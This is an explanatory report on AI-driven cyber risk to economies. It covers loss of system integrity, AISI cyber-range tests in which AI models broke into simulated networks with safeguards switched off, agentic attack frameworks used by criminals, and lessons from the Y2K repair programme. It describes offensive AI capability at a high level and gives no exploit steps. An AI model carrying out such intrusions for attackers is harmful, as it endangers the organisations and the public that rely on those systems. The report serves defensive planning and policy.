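# Preparing economies for a period when networked computers cannot be trusted

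## What it means for networked computers to become untrustworthy

Modern economies depend on networked computers to take payments, schedule deliveries, hold medical records and control pumps. Attackers have always managed to break into some of them. Governments and companies in 2026 worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could, within a few months, make attacks on software so much cheaper and faster that a large part of an economy's computers would be down, compromised or of doubtful integrity at the same time, for weeks or months. An economy can prepare by repairing software beforehand, learning to run essential services without networks, and practising how to rebuild. How much these measures help depends on what has gone wrong with the computers.

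### Down, wrong or unknown

In the simplest case, a system is down, which engineers call a loss of availability. For example, a petrol station's card terminals cannot reach the bank, so customers pay cash or drive away. Such an outage can be expensive, but nobody is misled, because everyone can see that the system isn't working.

A loss of integrity is harder to notice. The system keeps running, but its records or commands may be false. At a water works, for example, the control screen could show a normal chlorine level while the dosing pump delivers three times the correct dose. The staff would have no reason to intervene until people fell ill.

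Computers can also become untrustworthy when nobody can tell which ones are affected. For example, a supermarket chain might learn that a stranger has had an administrator's password for a month. Most of its tills, freezers and warehouse computers would probably be fine, but nobody would know which.

False data and uncertainty about how far an intrusion has spread both push operators to switch off machines that still work. A compromised machine keeps doing harm while it runs, because it passes bad records to other systems and into the backups, and gives the intruder a path to the next machine. An operator can switch a machine off in minutes, but checking it takes far longer. Suppose that idling a machine for a day does harm C, and that running it under an intruder's control would do harm L. Switching it off does less expected harm whenever the chance of compromise exceeds C/L. If a tampered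 dosing pump would do a thousand times the harm of an idle one, any chance of compromise above one in a thousand justifies switching it off. If the operator cannot tell which machines are compromised, the same reasoning applies to all of them, so they are all switched off together. Colonial Pipeline's managers made this kind of choice in May 2021, when ransomware hit the American company's business computers and they shut down the fuel pipeline itself as a precaution.

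Most of this trouble begins with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using it. The software maker can release a patch, a change that removes the flaw, but a patch protects only the machines where it is installed. Remediation is the work of finding vulnerabilities, fixing them, and testing and installing the fixes across all affected systems. A system's exposure window is the time between a vulnerability becoming known or usable and the fix being installed on that system. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before any fix exists.

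The type of failure depends on what the intruder does after getting in. Destructive malware makes systems or data unusable by erasing them (a wiper) or encrypting them (ransomware). An intruder in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and production lines, can issue false commands. The identity system, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, is the central service that controls who may log in to what. An intruder who takes it over can pass as any employee, so a break-in there casts doubt on everything else.

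Isolation means deliberately disconnecting vital systems from other networks while continuing to run them. Manual operation means delivering a service with people, paper and local controls instead of networked computers. Continuity planning means arranging in advance how essential work will go on. Rebuilding starts from a known-good copy, which is software, settings or data that the organisation has tested and kept where an attacker could not have changed them. Recovery then has three milestones: minimum service, when the essential service runs again in reduced form; core restoration, when the main systems are back in normal use; and full recovery, when all systems work and staff have cleared the backlog.

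### What a sudden jump in offence consists of

Attacks will increase suddenly rather than gradually only if finding flaws gets cheaper, turning them into exploits gets faster, and more attackers can work at once.

The best measurements of cost come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into from start to finish. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended network, where AISI had planted a route in for the model to find. AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with stronger controls and no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models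 solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gave the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI a few months earlier, failed every time.

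The test has limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists others: no security team was watching the network, it was smaller than most corporate networks, it had no cloud systems or real users, and a misconfiguration gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The result shows what the labour costs, but not that an AI model can quietly take over a defended company. At $168, an attacker may well find it worthwhile to target a small clinic that hardly justified several days of a skilled intruder's time.

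Patching speed matters because once a fix for open-source software is public, anyone can read it and work out what flaw it repairs. Attackers can then exploit that flaw against users who haven't installed the fix. *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026), an analysis for the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation at 11 days, down from a month. A firm that installs patches three weeks after disclosure used to finish about nine days before the average exploit, and now finishes ten days after it.

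The number of simultaneous attacks is growing because of "agentic" frameworks, programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of a break-in with little human direction. Security firms built them to test their clients' defences, but criminals can run many copies that search for weaknesses exhaustively and without breaks. Attar and Habib found that attackers had not yet widely deployed fully autonomous attacks, though they thought open models were close to making that possible. For essential services, the bigger change may be that their control systems are easier to understand. Hackers once had to spend a long time learning how the controls of a water plant or power station worked, but experts cited in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* say AI has cut that effort drastically.

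In September, Dave Chismon, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considered why AI should help attackers more than defenders when both have the same models. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarised the answer as being that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon started from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that all offensive problems are technical problems. Defenders also have to deal with permission, testing and downtime. An attacker can try again if its AI agent makes a mistake, but a mistake by a company's agent may take down the company's payroll.

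### The defenders' lead

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of putting it on general sale, so that they could find and patch flaws in important software first. The programme was called Project Glasswing. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. OpenAI and Google set up similar programmes, called Daybreak and Fairwind.

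All three rest on the idea of a defenders' lead. The strongest models appear first inside companies that can decide who uses them. Defenders then have some months before a model of similar ability appears with open weights, which means that anyone can download and run it, and its developer can neither withdraw it nor monitor its use. Nobody expects to stop the spread altogether. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that Mythos belonged to a class of capabilities likely to spread, and cited work by OpenAI and by China's 360 Digital Security Group.

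Restricted models have a short and shrinking lead over open-weight ones. In July 2026 AISI compared a recent open-weight model with older restricted models. It matched a Claude model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. This put it four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

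If open models trail by four to seven months, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Attar and Habib date the first dangerous open models to that summer, which fits the early end of the range, and they call the head start a one-time gift. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so by the same estimate open models would match it between March and June 2027. The NCSC says only that comparable ability will probably reach open models during 2027. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that attackers wait for open weights, although some already buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

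On 27 August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The signatories asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and raise its standards for the software it buys and builds. They asked governments to fund and coordinate defence, and AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with money and training. Axios pointed out that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. Many of them also sell security products or AI, so they have a commercial interest in the warning, though it may still be correct.

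### The evidence of autumn 2026

In late September, several months after the first warnings, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly found flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

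On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) described a rise in attacks using agentic frameworks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and attackers were pairing the frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission. Although the rise began in September, officials did not see it at the beginning of November. A national agency may need something like two months to recognise a change of this kind, which is a good part of the defenders' lead.

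Attar and Habib describe Japan and South Korea as the hardest-hit economies, with a wave of damaging attacks on financial institutions. Japan has allocated ¥10 billion (about $63 million) to cyber defence. South Korea has introduced legislation that would require executive-level security chiefs and impose fines for repeated breaches. Attar and Habib think neither step goes far enough, because much of the internet runs on open-source software that volunteers and nonprofits maintain with little money.

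On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of largely automated campaigns against several sectors of critical infrastructure since at least October. A presidential order requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI named no victims. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

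The FBI describes attackers who map a target's systems, test its login services, guess passwords and steal data. Its warning does not mention data-wiping malware or false commands to machinery, so it is evidence of more break-ins rather than of the disabling attacks the scenario assumes. But attackers can use the same stolen login to steal data or to disable systems. The FBI also advises organisations to let software isolate affected systems automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards, because these attacks move faster than people can respond. The software will then disconnect some healthy machines because of false alarms.

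Some intruders gained access years ago. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) mentions Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war, because its targets made little sense for ordinary espionage. It mostly used the administrators' own tools instead of malware, so its activity looked like routine maintenance. Patching a vulnerability does not remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. A state can also hold its access in reserve and use it everywhere on the same day, which a criminal seeking ransom has little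 reason to do.

### How bad it could get

The most alarming estimate comes from Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund. Attar and Habib wrote in November that it manages money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. They counted incidents from public disclosures, press coverage and company filings, corrected for reporting delays, and found steep growth in both the total and the share attributed to AI. They also used CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, in which zero-days have roughly doubled since the first capable open models came out. They argue that AI coding tools add new software, with new bugs, faster than anyone can secure it.

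These figures measure how often attackers find a way in, so estimating how much of an economy would stop as a result requires judgement. A count that draws on press coverage will also rise when AI attacks become news, even after correcting for reporting delays. Bridgewater is also an investor. It loses money if it reacts late, as its analysts acknowledge, and it may hold positions that gain if others come to share its fears. The one-in-three figure is probably best read as a guide to how much protection a cautious fund wants to buy.

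VandeHei and Allen interviewed more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security for the news site Axios. All of them reportedly agreed that attacks would be constant and highly disruptive over the next 18 months, and that outages would become routine in 2027. Outsiders cannot check this forecast, because it rests on private conversations and intelligence. The predicted disruption also comes partly from repairs. Most of the malfunctions of November 2026 seem to have come from organisations trying to secure their systems, and even in the interviewees' best case, people would lose bank access or air travel for a day because of botched, hurried upgrades.

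The NCSC's report of 24 November is much less alarming. It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks were also noisy, and so easy to detect. The report's strength is that it draws on actual incidents, but it covers only what attackers had done by November with the tools they had then, and it would miss any intruder stealthy enough to go unnoticed.

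A week later, after the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) took a graver tone and called on all organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies quotes the agency as finding it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. The agency still expected such attacks to be detectable, and it asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

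Bridgewater and the NCSC are closer than the headlines suggest, because Bridgewater is guessing about the next twelve months and the NCSC was mostly describing the previous three. They would disagree about how many organisations will have adopted the good practice that stops these attacks by the time open models catch up, though the NCSC is not especially hopeful about this either. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

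## The Y2K repair programme: how it was organised, whether it worked and how far it carries over

Governments and companies have tried once before to repair a whole economy's software ahead of a feared breakdown. In the late 1990s they searched their computers for a flaw in the handling of dates, known as the Y2K (year 2000) or millennium bug, which many people expected to stop vital systems as 1999 ended. By then the United States alone had spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing serious happened. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been small all along.

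### The flaw and its repair

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s usually stored a year as two digits, because memory was expensive and they assumed their programs would be replaced long before the century ended. Suppose a pension program works out a woman's age by subtracting her year of birth, 1934, from the current year. In 1999 it correctly computes 99 − 34 = 65. A year later it computes 00 − 34 = −34. Depending on the next line of code, the program may stop with an error, or it may drop the minus sign and keep running, falsely recording her age as 34 and refusing her a pension.

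Some programs had a related fault with leap years. Century years usually have no 29 February, but those divisible by 400, such as 2000, do, and some programmers had forgotten this exception.

Programs that worked with future dates were due to fail before 2000. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recalled that in 1986, when he worked at a bank, his manager noticed that its new accounting software used two-digit years. The software would mishandle 180-day deposits from 180 days before the end of 1999, then 90-day deposits, and finally current accounts. The board had already approved the software and refused to hear objections. The manager resigned, and the bank later spent heavily on repairs.

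The obvious repair was to find every two-digit year and add the missing digits. The New York Review of Books called this straightforward in concept but huge and tedious in practice, because the dates were in so many obscure places. Programmers therefore often used a shortcut called windowing, which keeps the two digits and adds a rule for reading them. With a "pivot" of 50, for example, the program reads 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. This works until two systems with different pivots exchange data. A system with a pivot of 30 will read "40" as 1940, while one with a pivot of 50 will read it as 2040.

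A cruder method was to set the computer's clock back so that it never reached 2000. The year 1972 was convenient because its dates fall on the same days of the week as in 2000. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), most repairs outside the United States were temporary rollbacks of this kind. Iraq's oil export pipeline operated with its computer clock set back.

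The US Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), published a guide in 1997 that divided Y2K repair into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of the whole effort, describes how federal agencies carried out the work.

Awareness meant getting the people in charge to treat Y2K as their own problem. The Defense Department said its turning point came in August 1998, when the Secretary of Defense told its leaders to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness.

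Assessment began with a list of every system. This was hard to compile because no federal agency started with a complete inventory of its computers, according to John Koskinen, who led the American effort. Staff then sorted the list by importance (triage). "Mission-critical" systems, without which an agency could not do its job, came first, and others could wait until after the new year. In the renovation phase, organisations rewrote a system's faulty code, replaced the system or got rid of it.

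Validation meant testing, often with the clock set forward. The housing department ranked the connections between its systems by risk. It then tested the riskiest connections, and all those with outside partners, under both the current date and a future one. The Defense Department traced the path information takes between systems during a mission, which it called a "thin line", and tested every system along it. It reported 31 major end-to-end tests and 56 large-scale integration tests.

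Testing the connections between systems mattered because two systems that work separately can still fail to work together. At the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site, the software that accounts for nuclear material began using four-digit years in its file names after the rollover to 2000. The program that transferred the files expected two digits, so the transfer failed. Staff followed their contingency plan and moved the data on magnetic tape until someone fixed the fault.

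In the implementation phase, organisations put the repaired systems into service. Many then froze other changes for the last months of 1999, since any new software could undo what they had tested. The Senate committee's list of incidents shows why they were cautious. In Manatee County, Florida, Y2K fixes garbled the utility bills of 20,000 customers, who got correct ones a month late. In Milwaukee, a phone company's Y2K update introduced so many errors into the telephone directory's government listings that the company agreed to reprint them. A freeze also creates a backlog, and GAO expected a rush of large computer projects after the rollover because agencies had put them off.

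### How governments coordinated the work

The American government started slowly. A federal working group formed in late 1995, and Congress held its first hearing in April 1996. From May 1997 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, required the 24 largest departments and agencies to report every quarter. In the first reports, 21 per cent of their mission-critical systems were ready. In its second report, OMB sorted the agencies into three tiers: four showed too little progress, 12 gave cause for concern and eight seemed to be on course. OMB later made the first two groups report monthly. A House subcommittee also gave agencies school-style grades, and the Energy Department said these got the attention of its senior managers.

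In January 1998 OMB moved the deadline for finishing from November 1999 to March 1999. Thirteen of the 24 agencies met it, and the other 11 still had nine months left before 2000, which they would not have had under the old deadline. Dorobek (1999) reported in *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* that 99 per cent of mission-critical systems were ready by November. In December the share was 99.9 per cent, up from 21 per cent 31 months earlier.

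The agencies reported these numbers themselves, but auditors checked much of the work behind them. GAO issued more than 160 reports and statements on Y2K, and the Defense Department's internal auditors issued over 200. In January 1998 GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no central Y2K management, no complete inventory and no schedule. The FAA set up a strong programme office in response, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent.

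President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order in February 1998, with Koskinen as chair. It oversaw the agencies and tried to get states and private companies to act. That April GAO advised it to set priorities for the whole government and to give each important service a lead agency responsible for testing it from end to end. In March 1999 OMB named lead agencies for 42 "high-impact" programmes, such as food stamps and Medicare, and later added a 43rd programme. The states ran ten of these programmes, so a federal department could have repaired all its own computers and still failed to deliver the benefit.

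The Senate committee thought there was too little time to make the private sector comply through regulation, except in industries such as finance where regulators already had the power. The President's Council relied on persuasion and information instead. It set up more than 25 working groups, each covering one part of the economy and led by one or more federal agencies. The groups worked with over 250 outside organisations, including many trade associations. The Energy Department, for example, tracked the power companies' progress through the industry's reliability council. From January 1999 the President's Council published quarterly assessments of each sector. When the voluntary surveys left gaps for railways, health care and local police, GAO suggested that compulsory disclosure might be needed. Later reports covered railways and health care.

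At first companies told each other very little. They feared that customers would sue them over anything they said about their products, and that sharing test results with competitors would break antitrust law. In July 1998 the Justice Department said that cooperation on Y2K did not by itself raise an antitrust problem. In October the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith and eased some of their antitrust worries. Large telephone companies then offered what they knew to smaller ones, and electricity companies held regional conferences on faulty chips and how to test for them. A second law, in July 1999, limited lawsuits over Y2K failures themselves.

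The law protected companies that spoke honestly about Y2K, but they could still be punished for misleading their shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, made clear that its anti-fraud rules covered what companies said about Y2K. It also took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness.

Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency money in October 1998, which agencies could use with White House approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*. Koskinen said the money helped greatly with needs that agencies discovered late. To find and keep programmers, the government rehired retired staff without the usual cut in their pay and let agencies offer others up to 25 per cent above their salary to stay.

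International coordination came later still, in December 1998, when the United Nations held a first meeting of national Y2K officials. About 120 countries sent delegates, and Koskinen recalled that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. Two months later the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened under UN auspices with World Bank money. It left repairs to each country. According to its final report (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000), it sent bulletins to officials in more than 170 countries about every ten days, organised 45 regional conferences, and arranged for 159 countries to report their condition before and after midnight.

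Britain set up an agency, Action 2000, alongside a private body, Taskforce 2000. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) reports in *The Y2K scare* that Action 2000 received £70 million for one scheme, to train small and medium-sized businesses. Anderson, who advised parts of the British government at the time, described its effort as muddled. Responsibility passed from a junior minister for small business to the Leader of the House of Commons, who had hardly any civil servants. When Action 2000 advised people to store a few weeks' supplies, government press officers rebuked it. Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to run a clearing house for information on hospital equipment because it could not verify every claim. The American Food and Drug Administration ran one, which received about 317,000 inquiries in 18 months.

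Nobody agreed on how to count the costs. OMB put federal spending at $8.34 billion. The Commerce Department put the American total at about $100 billion, while the consultancy Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ran from $200 billion, for private organisations alone, to $500 billion.

### The first days of 2000

In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) wrote that it could not predict the outcome of the Y2K problem because the data did not exist. By November Koskinen was confident about power, telephones, finance and transport, but told Congress that "not every system will be fixed", according to the International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999).

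A federal coordination centre monitored events around the clock from 30 December to 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). Its staff of up to 200 assumed that each sector was working normally, or "green", until someone reported otherwise. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 states stood ready at once for a single hazard. Many companies had extra technicians on site, and some foreign utilities switched to manual operation for the night.

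Hundreds of systems failed. GAO and the Senate committee recorded how long some of the repairs took:

| System | What went wrong | Back to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Wind-shear alerts at eight US aviation sites | Showed an error and stopped working | In about 2 hours |
| Godiva chocolate shop, New York | All systems failed, including the tills | Within 3 hours |
| Louisiana's check on entitlement to Medicaid | Rejected 29 February as a date | In about 10 hours |
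| Ground station for a US spy satellite system | Could not process the data | On 3 January |
| Police breath-testing instruments, Hong Kong | Stopped working | Within 10 days |
| Police dispatch, Navajo Nation | Seven of eight servers failed, so staff worked by hand | On 19 January |

The spy satellite failure was probably the most serious of these, and the Defense Department met its most urgent needs with backup procedures. The wind-shear alerts could have mattered in bad weather. The committee also listed problems abroad, including a fault that cut the output of a Ukrainian nuclear power station by 45 per cent and a failed boiler pump that left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heat. It could not verify each report, or be sure that Y2K was the cause.

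The chips embedded in machinery had caused the most alarm, but they rarely failed. According to the Senate Special Committee, experts in late 1998 expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to go wrong. Tests at the end of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001 per cent. If the world had about 50 billion such chips, as The New York Review of Books estimated, the expected number of faulty ones fell from at least a billion to about half a million.

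### Whether the repair mattered

Quiggin argued that governments and companies wasted most of the money. His best evidence came from places that had done little. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November Taskforce 2000 advised British travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Little went wrong there. Many small businesses in the United States were also unprepared, and they reported few failures.

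Quiggin thought that most organisations should have used "fix on failure", which means waiting for a system to go wrong and then repairing it, as businesses routinely do with other software bugs. But managers had no reason to suggest it. A manager who argued for waiting would save the company some money if nothing broke, but would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if something did, while one who repaired everything could always say that the repairs had worked. Quiggin thought this helped to explain why only English-speaking countries panicked, since people there sue more readily.

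Anderson had reached a similar view before the event. In 1998 he told colleagues that there was perhaps a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption. Cambridge University then surveyed the systems of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, whose work included treating patients, flying aircraft and running hotel-like student housing. None of the bugs it had found would have seriously harmed the university's operations if left unfixed until January 2000. He published this on 11 December 1999, so hindsight can't have shaped his view. He had also noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums while similar companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with much the same equipment, were doing nothing, so one group had to be wrong.

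Quiggin also relied on the absence of reported critical failures in 1999. Gartner had expected 35 per cent of failures to come in that year, so about twice as many should have followed in 2000. By this reasoning, no critical failures in 1999 meant none in 2000. But a year can pass without critical failures by chance. If they occur at random, at an average rate of three a year, about one year in twenty will have none. The 1999 record was therefore compatible with five or six critical failures in 2000, though hardly with hundreds. Organisations had also repaired many of their systems by then, so 1999 was a poor test of what would have happened without repairs.

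One of several answers from the programme's defenders was that many failures stayed out of sight. In surveys before the rollover, over 70 per cent of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. On the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. In Italy, courthouse systems failed in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari accidentally erased its 1999 data, and 20 small towns had trouble. But this answer supports the sceptics as much as it counters them, because if companies could repair the faults before anyone noticed, fix on failure had worked for those systems.

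Another answer was that less computerised countries had less to go wrong. Quiggin found this absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread, and added that countries with old mainframes should have suffered most. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Because of that adjustment, having fewer systems cannot explain the more than 150-fold difference. Some of the difference may have arisen because costs were easier to see in some countries than in others.

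The centre's better explanation was that late starters used other people's work. In 1996 repairing a line of mainframe code cost $1 to $2, and experts expected the price to pass $4 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents, because automatic tools became good at finding and correcting dates. Early starters had also tested power plants and lifts and found that few had serious problems, so nobody needed to test them all again. Multinational companies repaired their foreign branches and influenced the countries around them. Anderson's own survey includes a borrowed fix: Cambridge's large scanners would have failed without patches, which the makers had delivered in time.

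Quiggin replied that if borrowing was so easy, perhaps Australia should have done the same. That may be right for Australia, but some country had to go first, and those most dependent on computers had the most to lose by waiting.

Borrowed fixes also limit what a comparison between countries can establish. Suppose two countries each begin with 1,000 dangerous flaws (the numbers are invented). Suppliers' patches remove 95 per cent in both, leaving 50 in each. The careful country then removes 90 per cent of the rest and the careless one 30 per cent, so they enter the new year with 5 flaws and 35. Both have a quiet January, and the careful country seems to have wasted its money. Each would have faced all 1,000 flaws if nobody had made repairs, but January would have been much the same if each had started with only 40 and suppliers had fixed none of them. Comparing Italy with the United States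 therefore shows roughly what the extra American effort achieved, which seems to have been little, but not what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

Comparing people who used the same product with and without the fix is more useful. GAO found that after the rollover, 872 senders submitted at least 50,475 Medicare claims dated 1900 or 2099, and that officials traced most of these to health care providers that had not upgraded their systems. The Senate committee heard of shops that had not installed a free update to their card payment software and so charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped its updates lost access to its accounts. So the flaw was real and the fix worked. For most of these people the harm was a nuisance, though a longer loss of access could have ruined the trucking firm.

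These cases mostly come from small users. There is no record of a large bank leaving its main accounting system unrepaired, so nobody can observe what would have happened to one that did. In a later blog post, *Y2K*, Quiggin accepted that the work was worthwhile for mission-critical systems that depended on correct dates. A programmer who replied to him had worked on software for medical laboratories and had found faults that would have affected companies testing samples for millions of patients in Queensland. Samples spoil, so even a short failure could have left some patients without results. Quiggin objected mainly to the rest of the effort, which in his own organisation included checking whether the microwave ovens were compliant.

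The two sides therefore largely agree on what a government should do. The cooperation centre also concluded that the world had been right to repair critical services first and leave minor bugs for later. They still disagree about the cost, and that question remains unsettled because no government seriously compared the costs with the benefits afterwards. Australia's official report, for example, covered an estimated A$12 billion of spending in 17 pages.

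### How AI-found flaws differ from the date flaw

In 2026 several people called for an effort like the Y2K programme to repair the software flaws that AI models were finding. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told a Bloomberg podcast that society needed a "real large scale Y2K like effort", PiunikaWeb reported. He doubted that his bank or power company knew how to repair software fast enough. The technologist Anil Dash had made the comparison in April in *Y2K 2.0* (2026). He argued that organisations everywhere would have to update their systems at once, as they did before 2000, but this time without knowing which systems had the fault or when the deadline would fall.

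OMB had raised a similar objection in 2000, when GAO proposed applying the lessons of Y2K to computer security. OMB argued that Y2K was much simpler because it was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, while security threats keep changing. GAO accepted that Y2K was unique but replied that the management approach would carry over, especially having a single leader with the time to push every agency. Both can be right. Inventories, triage and published progress reports would help against any widespread software problem, but it is less clear whether they would be enough, because the date flaw was unusually easy to organise against.

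Everyone knew when the date would change, so managers could plan backwards from it and nobody could postpone it. The Australian Treasury pointed out at the time that this also let firms arrange alternatives, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. There are only estimates of when dangerous open models will arrive, and Krikorian's was 6 to 12 months. The American government needed 31 months to prepare its most important systems for Y2K, even though nobody disputed the date. AI tools should make the repairs faster this time, but an agency may still spend months finding out what systems it owns.

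The date flaw was also a single kind of mistake. A tool that found it in one program would find it in thousands of others, which is why the price per line fell so far. Testing was simple too, because anyone could set the clock forward and see what broke. Vulnerabilities, by contrast, take many forms, and a test that finds none does not prove that none exist. AI narrows this difference, since one model can look for many kinds of flaw, but it still can't give the clear yes or no that Y2K programmers often got from changing a clock.

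The lack of an adversary probably matters most, because the sceptics' case for fix on failure depends on it. That approach works when faults are easy to notice, occur more or less at random and do limited damage before someone repairs them. An attacker looks for the flaw that will do the most damage and can keep the break-in secret, as Volt Typhoon did for years, so a repair after the failure may come too late. A small clinic that ignored Y2K risked some wrong dates and rejected claims, whereas one that ignores a vulnerability today may lose all its records.

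Starting late also no longer has the advantages it had before 2000, when a company that waited could use cheaper tools and other people's findings while the flaw in its own systems grew no more dangerous. Today waiting makes a flaw more dangerous, because attackers learn from each published patch. A country that copied Italy's approach would leave itself open to attack. Setting back a clock would not delay the problem either. The nearest substitute is to disconnect the system, as operators in Nigeria did in 1999 with telephone companies that were not ready.

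Disclosing Y2K faults was also safer than disclosing security flaws is now. A public list of hospital devices that would fail in January 2000 helped hospitals and harmed nobody. A list of devices with unrepaired vulnerabilities would help criminals as much as hospitals, so software makers usually keep a flaw secret until they have a patch. The 1998 disclosure act's legal protections carry over more easily, since companies still fear lawsuits when they admit to problems. In 2000 Congress considered a similar Cyber Security Information Act to help companies share information with the government. Governments could also publish how many of their systems have the latest patches, much as OMB did for Y2K repairs, as long as they did not say which systems lacked them.

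Secrecy also causes problems when many outsiders have to help with repairs. The Senate committee worried that Y2K contractors had gained access to almost every large organisation's systems, and GAO criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for letting foreign nationals work on software critical to air safety. A rushed programme today would give contractors similar access, and this time some of them might be working for the attackers.

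Old programs contained a limited number of dates. Once programmers had corrected them, the job was largely over, and the President's Council closed three months after the rollover. Vulnerabilities may not run out in the same way. After his team fixed 271 of them in a single Firefox release with the help of Mythos Preview, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, saw "light at the end of the tunnel" and thought defenders could win decisively (quoted in Willison, 2026). That may be right for Firefox, which has a skilled team and can update itself on its users' machines.

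The number of flaws in an economy's software falls only while people remove them faster than they add new ones. Krikorian (2026), in *It's the End of the Internet as We Know It*, pointed to the millions of shop owners, clinicians and others who now have AI write programs for them, often with no security review. A better AI model may also find flaws that older tools missed. Mythos Preview, for example, found one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that other automated tools had checked five million times without detecting it. A repair programme could still clear most of the backlog in important software, but it would then have to continue as maintenance, with a permanent budget, whereas the Y2K offices could close.

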